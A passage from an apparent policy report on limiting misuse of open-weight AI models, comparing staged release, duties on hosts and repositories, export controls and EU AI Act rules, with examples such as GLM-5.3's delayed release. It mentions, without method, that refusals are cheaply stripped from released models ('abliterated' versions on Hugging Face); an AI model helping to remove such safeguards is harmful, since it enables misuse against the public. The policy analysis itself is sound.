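If a model fails such a test, or passes too narrowly, developers and governments have a few ways to limit the harm, each of which affects different people.

| Lever | Who it can reach | Who it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer and its vetted early users | Everyone who downloads the weights at the last stage |
| Duties on commercial hosts | Companies that serve the model, and their customers | People who run it on machines they control |
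| Duties on repositories | People who look for models on large public sites | People who already have copies or share them privately |
| Export controls on models | Developers and hosts under that government's law | Foreign developers, and misusers at home |
| Export controls on chips | Foreign developers training future models | Anyone using models that are already public |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Developers that offer models in the EU | People who alter a model cheaply and anonymously |

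Staged release means opening access gradually, so that a developer can look for problems while it can still change its plans. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026 it said that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay the weights for two weeks, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Selected security partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay by safety before. (Concordia AI wrote its risk framework together with Z.ai, so he isn't a wholly independent observer.)

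Two weeks is very short compared with the time needed to repair software. If the maintainers of those 269 projects had first heard of the 2,436 vulnerabilities when the delay began, they would have had to fix about 174 a day to finish before it ended. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. A staged release helps most when the developer is prepared to stop before the last stage. In the framework proposed by Tse and colleagues, a developer suspends the release of a model that crosses a red line, and can keep a model with tolerable risks behind an API or release it only to approved users.

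Hosts and repositories can still limit some misuse after the weights are released. A law could require commercial hosts to run a filter, which would protect against customers who can't run the model themselves. Repositories, the websites from which people download models, could check who uploads altered versions and remove versions made for harm. They could find many altered models with an ordinary search, as CBS News did when it found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under "abliterated", a term for models whose refusals someone has removed.

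Removing models altered not to refuse requests from hosting platforms would have limits. Uploaders could choose less obvious names, and Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, which makes careful checking expensive. Casper and colleagues say that such platforms already struggle to identify models that break their rules. Many people also have harmless reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. The main benefit would be to make misuse harder for casual misusers, so that a closed model's filter still matters for a larger share of people. Removal would do little to stop a skilled group that can strip the safeguards itself.

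Khawam thinks export controls work only at the right chokepoints, and that published weights aren't one. The U.S. order of June 2026 that took Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks worked because Anthropic ran the models, so the users it cut off were already subject to a filter. According to an article in Just Security, applying similar controls to open models would force developers to verify their users' identities, which would end open access, and would do little about misuse within the United States.

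American law also has little direct hold over Chinese developers, which publish many of the strongest open models. The United States can restrict their trade with American companies or their supply of chips. Chip controls act slowly because they affect only future models, and smugglers get around them. Gomes cites an American case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors. The Chinese government could act before a release. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 it was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI that would include open-weight models. If it adopted them for commercial or strategic reasons, they might also reduce misuse abroad.

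The EU's AI Act applies to developers that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents, even if they release them under an open licence. These duties come closest to the testing that Amodei wants, and they can affect a decision to publish while the developer can still reverse it.

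The rules apply much less to people who modify a model than to its original developer. Modifiers take on a developer's duties only if their changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Gomes points out that removing the safeguards takes so little computing that it falls below any such threshold. Lowering the threshold would impose those duties on thousands of hobbyists and small companies, and the people who most want a model without safeguards would probably still upload it anonymously.
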